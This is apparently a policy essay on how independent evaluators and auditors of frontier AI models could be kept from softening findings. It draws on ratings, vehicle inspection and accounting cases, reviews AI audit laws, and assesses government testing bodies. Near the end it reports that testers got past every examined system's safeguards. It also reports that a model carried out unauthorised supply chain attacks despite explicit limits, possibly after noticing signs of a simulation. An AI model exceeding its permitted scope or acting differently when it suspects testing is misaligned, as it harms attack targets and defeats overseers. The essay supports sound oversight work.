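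Evidence from related markets is mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examined governments' credit ratings from 2000 to 2016. Ratings from Moody's and S&P were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after another competitor, DBRS, did. Tighter regulation seemed to weaken any tendency to inflate ratings. Becker and Milbourn cite research in which insurance ratings improved when a single incumbent agency gained a competitor, and other work that found benefits from competition among stock analysts. Investors who use the analysts' advice pay for it indirectly, so the analysts have less reason to please the companies they cover.

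Becker and Milbourn caution that ratings are an unusual business, partly because it can take years to find out whether a rating was right. AI evaluation has a similar problem. If an evaluator misses a model's tendency to deceive its users, nobody may notice until long after the developer has replaced the model.

### Vehicle tests in New York and Chile

Customers want their vehicles to pass emissions tests, but other people breathe the pollution if a polluting car passes. New York State lets private garages do the testing and fixes the price, so garages can't compete by charging less. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages and other facilities between 2007 and 2010. It compared pass rates at facilities with more and fewer competitors nearby, adjusting for the area and each vehicle's model, age and mileage.

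An extra competitor within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, from an average of 93%. Only 7% of vehicles failed, so that increase meant passing about one in every 100 vehicles that should have failed. The first competitor had roughly three times the average effect.

Bennett and colleagues couldn't observe cheating directly, but the pattern is hard to explain in other ways. Pass rates didn't rise with the number of nearby competitors, and if anything fell, at facilities that tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as those of police departments and utilities. The effect of competition was also concentrated in vehicles from before 2001, whose tests were easier to manipulate. Facilities in their first year responded to competition much more strongly than established ones. New facilities had few regular customers and often closed quickly, so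 they badly needed business.

*Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) reports that the effect is far larger in a market with few firms. Chile's government decides how many firms may inspect vehicles in each area, and about half of the areas in the study had only one. Between 2013 and 2024, the government let more firms into 13 areas. Barahona and colleagues used more than 15 million inspections of older vehicles to see how existing firms responded when a competitor arrived.

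Their overall pass rates rose by nearly ten percentage points. The emissions pass rate rose by about five points from 90%, so the firms failed half as many polluting vehicles as before. The effect was strongest where a monopoly had ended, and further competitors made little difference. Barahona and colleagues think this explains the small effect in New York, where most garages already had many competitors. Air pollution also rose by about 20% in the affected areas, which makes it unlikely that the old monopolies had simply been too strict.

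They recommend that firms compete for the right to be an area's only inspector. If that isn't politically possible, the government could assign drivers to stations and charge those who switch.

This working paper's estimates may change, but it is the closest of these studies to frontier AI in the number of competitors. Its results are a reason not to let developers choose among a few evaluators, as they can now, but they don't show that one evaluator would be better than several. Chilean drivers can't avoid inspection, and the government can take away an inspector's concession. While AI evaluation is voluntary, developers could refuse to be evaluated by a lone evaluator, and nobody could take away its position if it did poor work.

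Developers also differ from drivers in what they want from a test. A vehicle certificate is equally valid whichever garage issues it, so a driver loses nothing by choosing a lenient one. A developer that volunteers for an evaluation wants people to believe the report, and they would put little trust in praise from an evaluator known to be lenient. This reason to avoid lenient evaluators may weaken once the law requires an audit. From 2028, a developer covered by the Illinois law might care more about whether the audit satisfies the state than about the auditor's reputation.

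### Europe's audits of online platforms

The European Union has already required audits in a field that had no established audit profession. Under Article 37 of its Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The companies choose the auditors. Big accounting firms wrote many of the first reports, which came out in late 2024. EY audited Google and Meta, and KPMG audited TikTok. X hired FTI Consulting, and the Wikimedia Foundation hired a smaller specialist, Holistic AI, to audit Wikipedia.

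The Act includes several familiar independence rules. Fees can't depend on the result, and nobody can audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. An auditor also can't sell the platform related services in the 12 months before or after the audit.

Several of the first reports reached negative overall opinions, so the auditors weren't simply approving their clients. Critics have objected more to the standards behind the opinions than to the opinions themselves. The Act requires platforms to reduce "systemic risks" but doesn't define precisely how much reduction is enough, so auditors relied partly on definitions and benchmarks that the platforms supplied. The lack of a clear standard also made the auditors' work harder, because they had to give "reasonable" assurance about duties whose meaning was still unsettled. An AI auditor would face the same difficulty if the law required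 it to check that a developer had managed catastrophic risk adequately.

The legal requirement produced auditors quickly, but mostly from large firms that could move existing staff into the new work. It is too early to tell whether platforms will replace strict auditors. Frontier AI audits may be harder to staff this way, since they need people who can test a model as well as people who can review a company's procedures.

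### The case for new evaluators

New evaluators could still help by examining developers and dangers that nobody outside the companies covers now. If they brought their own methods and funders, shared blind spots would be less common. Governments and the public would also depend less on METR, whose work would be hard to replace if it lost its access or its donors.

New entrants don't make evaluators less dependent on developers. If ten evaluators rather than five share the work of five developers, each has fewer opportunities and is easier to replace. Suppose an adverse finding raises the chance that a developer ends the relationship by 50 percentage points when there are five evaluators, and by 70 when there are ten. An evaluator with a relationship worth 10 would then have 7 at risk instead of 5. The relationship might also be worth less, since more evaluators would share the same work,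 but the evaluator would have less at risk than before only if that value fell below about 7.1.

New evaluators are therefore likely to improve evaluations only if developers can't choose freely among them and hide unwelcome results. A third party could assign the evaluators. Or developers could announce each evaluation before it starts and commit to publishing the outcome, so that a missing report would be obvious. The FRONTIER Act, a US bill, would create a market of private verifiers, which could reward leniency without a safeguard of this kind.

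Publication wouldn't stop a developer from picking an evaluator it already knew to be lenient, so buyers and regulators would also need to know which evaluators do good work. Brundage and colleagues propose that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for public assessments of the quality of audits and auditors. They also want an accreditation programme with several tiers and endorsements for specialties. Public assessments would give a new evaluator a reputation to protect sooner, which might make it less lenient than New York's new garages were.

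### More money than people

The field grew quickly in 2026. METR and Vals AI both hired many people and raised tens of millions of dollars, and Accenture entered through Faculty. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that AVERI, which launched publicly in January, had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. But AVERI doesn't plan to conduct audits itself, so its growth doesn't directly add to the number of evaluators.

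Qualified people are harder to find than funding. Kahn reports that few people combine the technical and governance knowledge that AI auditing needs, and that the companies they would audit often hire them away with lucrative offers. Brundage proposes building "dream teams" of people from an accounting firm, a cybersecurity testing firm, an AI safety nonprofit and perhaps a university.

Mixed teams could stretch the supply of specialists. Fifty specialists could fill eight teams of six, or 25 teams if each had two specialists and four people from other fields. However, the 25 mixed teams might miss dangers that the eight expert teams would catch. The two specialists on each mixed team would also strongly influence their colleagues' conclusions, so any bias they shared would be difficult to correct.

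Counting organizations can also overstate growth in evaluation capacity. If six people leave METR to start a new evaluator, the number of organizations rises without adding capacity, and the founders probably bring METR's methods and assumptions with them. A new evaluator that recruits from cybersecurity or aviation safety and trains people itself would take longer to become useful, but it would add capacity and be less likely to share the existing evaluators' blind spots.

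## Licensing and punishing evaluators who are hard to replace

Governments could license evaluators and inspect their work. A licensing authority usually sets conditions for entry, such as technical skill and freedom from conflicts of interest, and can suspend or expel anyone who later falls short. People harmed by bad work may also be able to sue. Both threats give an evaluator more to lose if it is caught softening a finding, which would be useful in AI because few evaluators have many other clients to lose.

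But the authority has to be willing to carry out its threat. If only two organizations can do an assessment that the law requires, expelling one could delay releases or force the government to waive the requirement. The evaluators know this, so they may not take the threat seriously.

### How scarcity weakens the threat

In the example used throughout, an adverse finding puts 5 at risk, while softening it carries an expected loss of 3 (a 10% chance of losing 30). Suppose the evaluator also needs a licence, and losing it would cost another 40. If the authority always revokes the licence of an evaluator it catches, the expected loss from softening rises to 7, which is more than the 5 at risk from an adverse finding. If it revokes the licence half the time, the expected loss is 5, and the evaluator has no financial reason to prefer either choice. If it does so a quarter of the time, the expected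 loss is 4, and the evaluator again has a financial reason to soften the finding.

An authority will probably hesitate more if removing an evaluator would stop a lot of work. Suppose N evaluators of equal size share all the required assessments, and each could quickly increase its workload by a fraction g. If the authority removes one, the share of assessments that nobody can do is

(1 − g(N − 1)) / N

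or zero if the result is negative.

| Evaluators | Work left undone with 10% spare capacity | With 25% | With 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 45% | 38% | 25% |
| 3 | 27% | 17% | None |
| 5 | 12% | None | None |
| 11 | None | None | None |

If evaluators have 10% spare capacity, the authority needs eleven of them before it can remove one without stopping any work. If they have 50%, it needs only three. Only evaluators that can test for the same danger count toward these totals, so some fields may have just one or two even if a dozen organizations are licensed.

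The table assumes that the expelled evaluator's staff stop working. If they join its competitors, the lost capacity may return within months.

### What happened to Andersen, KPMG and ChuoAoyama

Accounting offers one example of how authorities treat a firm that is hard to replace when they catch it breaking the rules. In March 2002 US prosecutors charged Arthur Andersen, then one of the five biggest accounting firms, with obstructing justice by destroying documents about Enron. Clients began leaving before the trial. A jury convicted the firm in June, and it stopped auditing listed companies by the end of August. Most of its listed clients and many of its audit teams moved to the four remaining big firms. The market coped because those firms had room for them. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, but by then almost nothing was left of the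 firm.

Three months later, prosecutors treated KPMG, one of the four big firms left, much more gently. KPMG admitted helping wealthy clients evade about $2.5 billion in tax through fraudulent shelters. Prosecutors agreed to defer and eventually drop the case if KPMG paid $456 million, gave up part of its tax business and accepted an outside monitor. The attorney general, Alberto Gonzales, said that convicting an organization could harm innocent workers and even the national economy. The shortage of big accounting firms probably influenced the decision, but the case is only suggestive, because KPMG had also admitted wrongdoing and the offence concerned tax advice, not audits.

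In May 2006 Japan's financial regulator ordered ChuoAoyama, one of the country's four largest audit firms, to stop statutory audits for two months because of its part in an accounting fraud at the cosmetics company Kanebo. The suspension ran through July and August, after the busy season for companies whose financial year ends in March. *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation* (Skinner and Srinivasan, 2012) found that about a quarter of the firm's clients left after the suspension. Larger companies and those with more room to grow were more likely to leave. Lawsuits against auditors played almost no role in Japan, so Skinner and Srinivasan attribute the departures to the firm's damaged reputation. The firm changed its name to Misuzu, became involved in another client's accounting scandal, and wound down in 2007.

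A two-month suspension can therefore do far more damage than the regulator intends. But ChuoAoyama's clients could move to three other large firms or to a new Japanese firm set up by PwC, the international network to which ChuoAoyama belonged. Many chose the new firm. An AI developer whose evaluator was suspended might have to wait for it to return. The suspension would then do less harm to the evaluator and more to the system of required assessments. Some developers might also be glad to keep an evaluator known for leniency.

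The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal policy for Congress, studied concentration in auditing in 2008. The four biggest firms audited 98% of listed companies with revenue above $1 billion. Of the large companies it surveyed, 82% thought they had three or fewer auditors to choose from, and about 60% considered competition insufficient. GAO nevertheless concluded that the concentration did not call for immediate action, because it had found little evidence of serious harm so far and no agreement on a remedy. That conclusion was about a market with four very large firms, so it offers little reassurance about a market with one or two qualified evaluators.

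Authorities can be much harsher when a firm is easy to replace. In 2024 the SEC permanently suspended BF Borgers, a Colorado firm that audited hundreds of mostly small listed companies, for what it called a massive fraud. The misconduct was unusually bad, but the SEC also didn't have to worry about leaving large companies without an auditor.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9925, would set up a federal licensing system for AI evaluators. It concerns companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places its heaviest duties on those that spend the most. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million over the previous three years and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, those thresholds rise to $5 billion and $10 billion.

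Every large developer would need an annual audit of whether it follows its own published safety framework. The auditor would need experience with frontier safety experts but wouldn't need a licence. The developer would choose the auditor and could pay it, but payment couldn't depend on the result. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other.

Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed verifier, which the bill calls an "independent verification organization". The verifier would have to judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks, whereas a compliance auditor could approve a developer that faithfully followed a weak framework. The verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk,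 it would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

The developer would choose its verifier, and the bill would not stop it from replacing a strict verifier with another licensed one. The bill bans contingent fees for the annual audit but leaves the verifiers' conflict rules to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write them. Verifiers would have to disclose their funding sources, check their staff and leaders for conflicts, and show that they are independent of the AI industry as a whole. Depending on how the Under Secretary defined independence, this last requirement could exclude much of the current field. For example, Accenture sells products with Anthropic, and METR relies on free model time from developers.

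#### Losing a licence

The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence on grounds that include a misleading application, lost independence, obsolete methods or a failure to meet its legal duties. A verifier would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it could show that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer was at fault for not making it.

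That exception is a good idea because it rewards verifiers for reporting problems. But it could also encourage them to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves, which would make serious warnings harder to notice.

Compulsory revocation seems much too blunt for a market with few verifiers. A verifier has seven days to send a supplementary report after it decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. Read literally, the bill could make a verifier lose its licence for sending that report on the eighth day. The regulations could require corrective action for minor failures, but the bill provides no fine for verifiers. Its fines of up to $1 million a day for violating the assessment rules apply only to developers.

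The duty to hire a verifier begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with room for a client. This avoids requiring assessments that nobody can do, but a single verifier with room for one client would start that year for every very large developer. The duty also continues if that verifier later loses its licence. A developer could then be fined for each day it lacked a verifier, although the attorney general wouldn't have to sue. This would give the Under Secretary a strong reason not to revoke the licence. A grace period in the regulations would help developers, but their models would go unassessed while it lasted.

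The bill also removes most of the threat of lawsuits. If a model causes a catastrophe, a licensed verifier that assessed it is immune unless the verifier's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The victim would need clear and convincing evidence, and a verifier that had followed the rules couldn't be liable. One practical argument for this protection is that few small organizations could insure themselves against damage that might exceed $1 billion. But Reynolds and Francis thought the fear of lawsuits helped keep big accounting firms honest. Without that fear, a verifier would mainly worry about losing its licence, which the government may be reluctant to take away.

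Verifiers could hire specialist subcontractors, which might make the verifiers easier to replace. If a consulting firm lost its licence, another verifier could hire the same specialists in biology or AI scheming. But every verifier might depend on the same specialist, and this wouldn't be apparent from the number of licences. GAO would have to review the market each year, including the number of verifiers, their capacity, and threats to their independence. It could also look for shared subcontractors. The first review would be due within a year of the bill becoming law, probably before any developer had to hire a verifier, so Congress would have time to respond if GAO found only one or two verifiers.

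#### Support, criticism and prospects

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, according to Jay Obernolte's office (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Scott Franklin, one of the Republicans, stressed that it covers only a "handful of companies". That keeps the burden off smaller firms, but verifiers would have very few clients. Suhas Subramanyam, one of the Democrats, called the bill imperfect but an important step.

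Fathom, which says it developed the verifier model, supported an earlier draft that was part of the proposed Great American AI Act. A Fathom writer argued in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that the public relies almost entirely on what developers choose to disclose. Industry critics objected to the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and its data-sharing requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. They were concerned about the burden on developers, but the revocation rules create a risk that auditing will be too lenient.

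The bill would also stop states from imposing their own audit duties on developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office lists the Illinois law among the bill's targets. If the federal system started with too few verifiers, states couldn't fill the gap with stricter audits.

In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action on the bill since its referral to two House committees the day it was introduced. The bill will expire if it hasn't become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

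### What Illinois and California have enacted

Illinois's AI safety law resembles those of California and New York, but of the three, only Illinois requires an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the text that lawmakers passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, a developer must hire an auditor each year and may pay it. As in the federal bill, the payment can't depend on the audit's result, and neither side can have a financial interest in the other.

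Illinois doesn't license auditors. Any organization with the required competence can do the work, which makes auditors easier to replace, but the state has no license to revoke. A developer that fails to get an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A thorough audit could cost more than $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the audit duty's $500 million revenue threshold. The law sets no penalty for an auditor that does poor work. It entitles the attorney general to see only a copy of the audit report redacted by the developer, which would make poor work harder to discover.

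California has done more to regulate auditors but doesn't require frontier developers to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on September 9, 2026. One, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to write, by 2028, criteria for approving verifiers and procedures for suspending or removing them. Grounds for suspension include conflicts of interest, misleading statements and lapses in cybersecurity. A verifier may accept payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", but not payment that depends on the result. The office of Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote the law, describes the system as voluntary, so an AI company can avoid a strict verifier by hiring none.

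From 2029, the other law will bar anyone who hasn't registered from selling or carrying out the AI audits it covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Registered auditors can't negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. If this rule had applied, the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic would have had to postpone the talks or leave the project. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the requirements, and the state's accountancy board would investigate complaints against them.

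| Law or bill | Must a developer hire an evaluator? | Who chooses and pays? | What can happen to a poor evaluator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, each year from 2028 | The developer | No specific penalty |
| California SB 813 | No | A company may hire and pay a verifier | Suspension or loss of approval |
| California AB 1405 | No | Registered auditors sell their services | Removal from the register and referral for enforcement |
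| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Yes, if large | The developer | No specific penalty |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed assessment | Yes, if very large | The developer chooses, with payment rules left to regulators | Loss of licence |

Under all of these measures, the developer still chooses its evaluator. California can remove auditors more safely than the federal government could under the FRONTIER Act, because California's audits are voluntary and removing an auditor would not halt a required frontier assessment. California will lose this advantage if it later makes audits compulsory. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

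### Penalties that leave evaluators in business

Accounting regulators can punish a firm without closing it. In 2004 an SEC judge barred Ernst & Young from taking on new listed audit clients for six months. It had done business with the software company PeopleSoft while auditing it, much as Accenture sells products with the company it evaluates. In 2015, nine years after suspending ChuoAoyama, Japan's regulator barred Ernst & Young's Japanese affiliate from new business for three months over its audits of Toshiba and fined it 2.1 billion yen. Both firms could keep auditing their existing clients.

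A ban on new clients would have little effect on an AI evaluator that already worked with most of the developers. A ban on evaluating new models would have more effect, since developers release them several times a year, but it would create the same gap in assessments as a suspension.

#### Fines

A fine doesn't stop any assessments unless it bankrupts the evaluator, but it is hard to make large enough. In the example above, with no licence at stake, a fine would have to exceed 20 to remove the temptation (10% × (30 + 20) = 5). A fine of 20 is twice the value of the whole relationship with the developer. A specialist nonprofit might not survive it, and its donors would pay most of it.

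A big firm could treat the same fine as a cost of doing business. The SEC fined Ernst & Young $100 million in 2022 because employees had cheated on ethics exams and the firm had misled investigators. The firm's global network had revenue of about $45 billion that year, 450 times the fine. A fine based on revenue would affect large and small evaluators more equally.

#### Barring individuals

An authority could bar the person who approved a misleading report and let the organization continue its work. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act both require a lead auditor or assessor to sign, so it would be clear who was responsible, but neither provides for barring that person.

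Individual penalties would deter deliberate softening best, because they would punish the people who made the decision and not just their employer. They would work much less well against unconscious bias, since a signatory who sincerely misjudged the evidence might not have behaved differently under threat. Fear of a lifetime ban could also drive people away from a field that already struggles to hire. Short bans for carelessness and long ones for deception would reduce that problem. Banning one person can also halt work at an organization with only one qualified leader, which is another reason to train a deputy.

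#### Repeating assessments

The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary demand an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate earlier findings. Unlike a fine, an extra assessment can correct the public record. It also makes a lenient verifier less attractive, because the developer may have to be assessed again. But the bill doesn't require a different verifier to do the extra assessment, and an organization checking its own work has reason to confirm it.

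A public testing body could instead repeat a random sample of assessments, as the back-checkers did in Gujarat. Suppose it re-tested 20% of them and caught half of the softened findings in that sample. The evaluator's chance of exposure would rise from 10% to 19%, and its expected loss from 3 to 5.7, which is more than the 5 at risk, even without a fine or loss of licence. The body wouldn't need enough staff to replace the private evaluators, but it would need the same access to models and records. Under proposals for compulsory government review, officials would go further and test every covered model themselves.

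#### Keeping a team in reserve

Standby capacity would make the threat of removal believable again. Covering five developers with a team of six each would take 30 people. If each team belonged to a different organization, one reserve team, or 20% more staff, would let the authority suspend any one of them. If one organization ran three of the teams, suspending it would require three reserve teams, or 60% more staff. An authority could save money by limiting how many developers one evaluator covers, but each evaluator would then have fewer other clients to lose through misconduct.

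Reserve teams could spend most of their time re-testing samples of other evaluators' work. This would keep their skills current and teach them how each developer's systems work before they had to take over. Government or a levy on developers would have to fund them, since no developer would hire a standby team in case its evaluator failed.

The authority could also plan for an organization's staff to keep working in the field after it removes the organization, as happened less deliberately at Andersen. Evaluators could keep handover files, and their employment contracts could let staff move straight to a successor. This would work if the leadership had pressured competent staff to soften a report, but staff who had softened it themselves would take the same habits to their new employer.

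## What government testing bodies can do today

To repeat a sample of evaluations or check a developer's redactions, an organization must be able to test frontier models and must not depend on developers' goodwill. A public testing body seems the natural choice because taxpayers fund it and no developer can put it out of business. The three most important such bodies are the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the European Union's AI Office. Only the AI Office can legally force a developer to provide access to a model.

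### Powers, money and staff

The British government set up the UK institute in 2023 without regulatory powers. Developers let it test models before release under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The institute's head, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that "trusted relationships" made this testing possible, as quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. METR similarly depends on developers' goodwill.

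In October 2026, UK ministers promised stronger protections against AI threats. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, objected that the plans contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers (IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

The US centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, but the Trump administration renamed it in 2025 and again in 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main government contact for testing.

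The US centre relies on voluntary agreements too. It announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the administration's priorities, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Congress has never formally authorized the centre, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, so an administration can more easily reshape or sideline it.

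The US centre is also very small, with $10 million in funding in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts that at about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds $5 million from a temporary government loan and says the UK institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. Both comparisons imply a UK budget of $80 million to $90 million a year. Anthropic's pledge with Accenture averages more than twice the UK budget.

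The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them work on research funding, industrial policy or other parts of the EU's AI law rather than testing models.

| | UK institute | US centre | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to demand access | None | None | Yes, for models on the EU market |
| Budget | About $80–90 million a year | $10 million a year, plus a temporary loan | Part of the Commission's budget |
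| Staff | More than three times the US centre's | Less than a third of the UK institute's | More than 125, with many on other work |
| Publication | Publishes adverse findings on named models | Stopped publishing assessments in June 2026 | No duty to publish its evaluations |
| Political control | UK ministers | Commerce Department and, informally, the White House | European Commission |

### What Article 92 allows

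The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check whether its developer is complying with the law, if the documents the developer supplied are not enough to tell. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate "systemic risks", meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models, especially after a warning from a scientific panel that advises the Commission.

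The AI Office must first consult a board of representatives from the EU's member countries. The Commission can then request access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion, whereas the Illinois penalty for failing to get an audit is at most $3 million. Under Article 93, the Commission can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market.

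Article 92 allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to do the evaluation on its behalf. They must be independent of every AI provider, not just the one under evaluation. This is stricter than AEF-1, the evaluators' voluntary standard, under which they mostly have to disclose conflicts. A strict reading could exclude anyone who still holds shares in a developer, and perhaps organizations that rely on developers for free use of their models. The Commission would then have as much trouble finding eligible experts as everyone else does.

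For the experts who remain, the power should reduce p, the added chance that an adverse finding ends the relationship. A developer that disliked an expert's last report couldn't lawfully refuse access for the next evaluation. But it could still be slow or unhelpful, and an expert who hoped to work with the company on something else would have a reason to soften criticism.

It is unclear how far the AI Office has used its Article 92 power, which had been available for only four months at the start of December 2026. The UK institute's critical findings that autumn came from voluntary tests. An unused power may still help, since a developer has less reason to refuse an informal request when a formal one could follow. But developers may not take the threat seriously until the Commission has used the power.

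Article 92 has other limits. It doesn't require routine testing before release, so the AI Office may not act until a model has been on sale for some time. The law mainly covers models that developers place on the EU market, so it probably wouldn't apply to one that a company used only internally or offered only to American organizations. Article 92 also doesn't give the experts a right to publish their findings.

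### Which kinds of dependence remain

A publicly funded body doesn't rely on fees from developers, but developers can still influence it through access, computing power and expertise. The UK and US bodies depend on developers to grant access voluntarily. In the earlier example, the risk of losing access was enough to tempt an evaluator that received no fees to soften a finding. A public body that relies on voluntary access has a similar problem, although its officials wouldn't lose business or pay if a developer refused access.

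Computing power may be the easiest dependence to remove. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports on a hacking test in which the median run of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cost the equivalent of $168. Twelve runs at that price would cost about $2,000, which even the US centre could afford. Building the test took the UK institute five months and presumably cost far more. But a public body that pays for model time still depends on the developer, because a model with private weights normally runs on servers the developer controls. Retraining a model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, also takes far more computing power than running a test.

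Public bodies recruit from the same small group of experts as everyone else. The US centre's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to work at OpenAI and founded the nonprofit from which METR grew. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told Congress that the experts the centre needs could easily earn more in the private sector. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that he wants to attract them for "tours of duty". Short terms would bring in current knowledge, but an official who expects to return to industry in two years may not want to upset a future employer. Barring officials from joining a developer they had recently evaluated would reduce that conflict but make recruitment harder.

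More money would help with pay. A House committee unanimously approved a bill that would establish the US centre in law with $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million.

### What voluntary access has produced

The UK institute has found many problems without any power to demand access. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of testing. Testers could get around the safeguards of every system they had examined, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The report also found that safeguards had improved. The time testers needed to find a general way past them rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. The report made no policy recommendations,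 which may have made it easier for ministers and companies to accept.

Developers have published some of the institute's findings. In July 2026 Transformer noted that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable, its most capable models, each listed several vulnerabilities that the institute had found. Neither listed any from the US centre. The US centre may still have found some, because the developers chose what to include and some of the centre's work is classified.

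The institute's own publications are better evidence of its freedom. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had attacked targets it had no permission to attack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes how testers switched off the model's cybersecurity safeguards, put it in a simulated network and gave it a task with a limited scope. In 29.2% of runs the model completed a supply chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Some runs still ended in a complete attack after the testers made the limits explicit in the instructions.

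The institute warned that the model might have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. OpenAI's usual safeguards are also designed to block such attacks. But the finding was unflattering because it showed disobedience, not just capability, and a developer would probably dislike it much more than a high score on a hacking test.

OpenAI kept cooperating. By early December the institute had tested a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, again with its safeguards disabled, which would be hard to arrange without the company's help. The model broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would manage this, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

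The institute reported that nobody was defending the simulated network, some standard protections were off, and a configuration error had given the models a better starting position than intended. Publishing these flaws made the result less dramatic, which is some evidence that the institute wasn't simply seeking publicity.

These findings suggest that p is low for the UK institute, at least with OpenAI. After a summer of break-ins by its agents, OpenAI would have attracted a lot of attention by shutting out a government body. But the findings don't show that the institute can publish everything. It published the September results after OpenAI had begun releasing the model, too late to embarrass the company by delaying the launch. In October the government didn't name all the models the institute was testing, so outsiders can't count the evaluations that produced no public report.

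The US centre shows that access to models does little for the public when the results aren't published. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, and the agreements allowed for testing in classified settings. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. Its work may still be excellent, but the public can't judge or use it.

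### Political control

A government can dismiss the head of its public testing body, though a developer can't. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over the US centre. It acted after realizing that he had worked for the company, according to Washington Post reporting cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. The head of NIST has since run the centre as acting director.

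Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. A rule against letting people who recently left a developer lead a body that tests its models could be reasonable, but it would apply equally to former employees of every developer. A director who sees this decision may worry about appearing too friendly to one company or too harsh on another, depending on which the White House favours.

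Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the centre's officials were informally reporting to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could be right. Earlier in the year, the centre had so little influence that it played only a minor part when the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. It seems to have tested Mythos days before the model went offline, but senior officials and business leaders apparently had much more say in the outcome.

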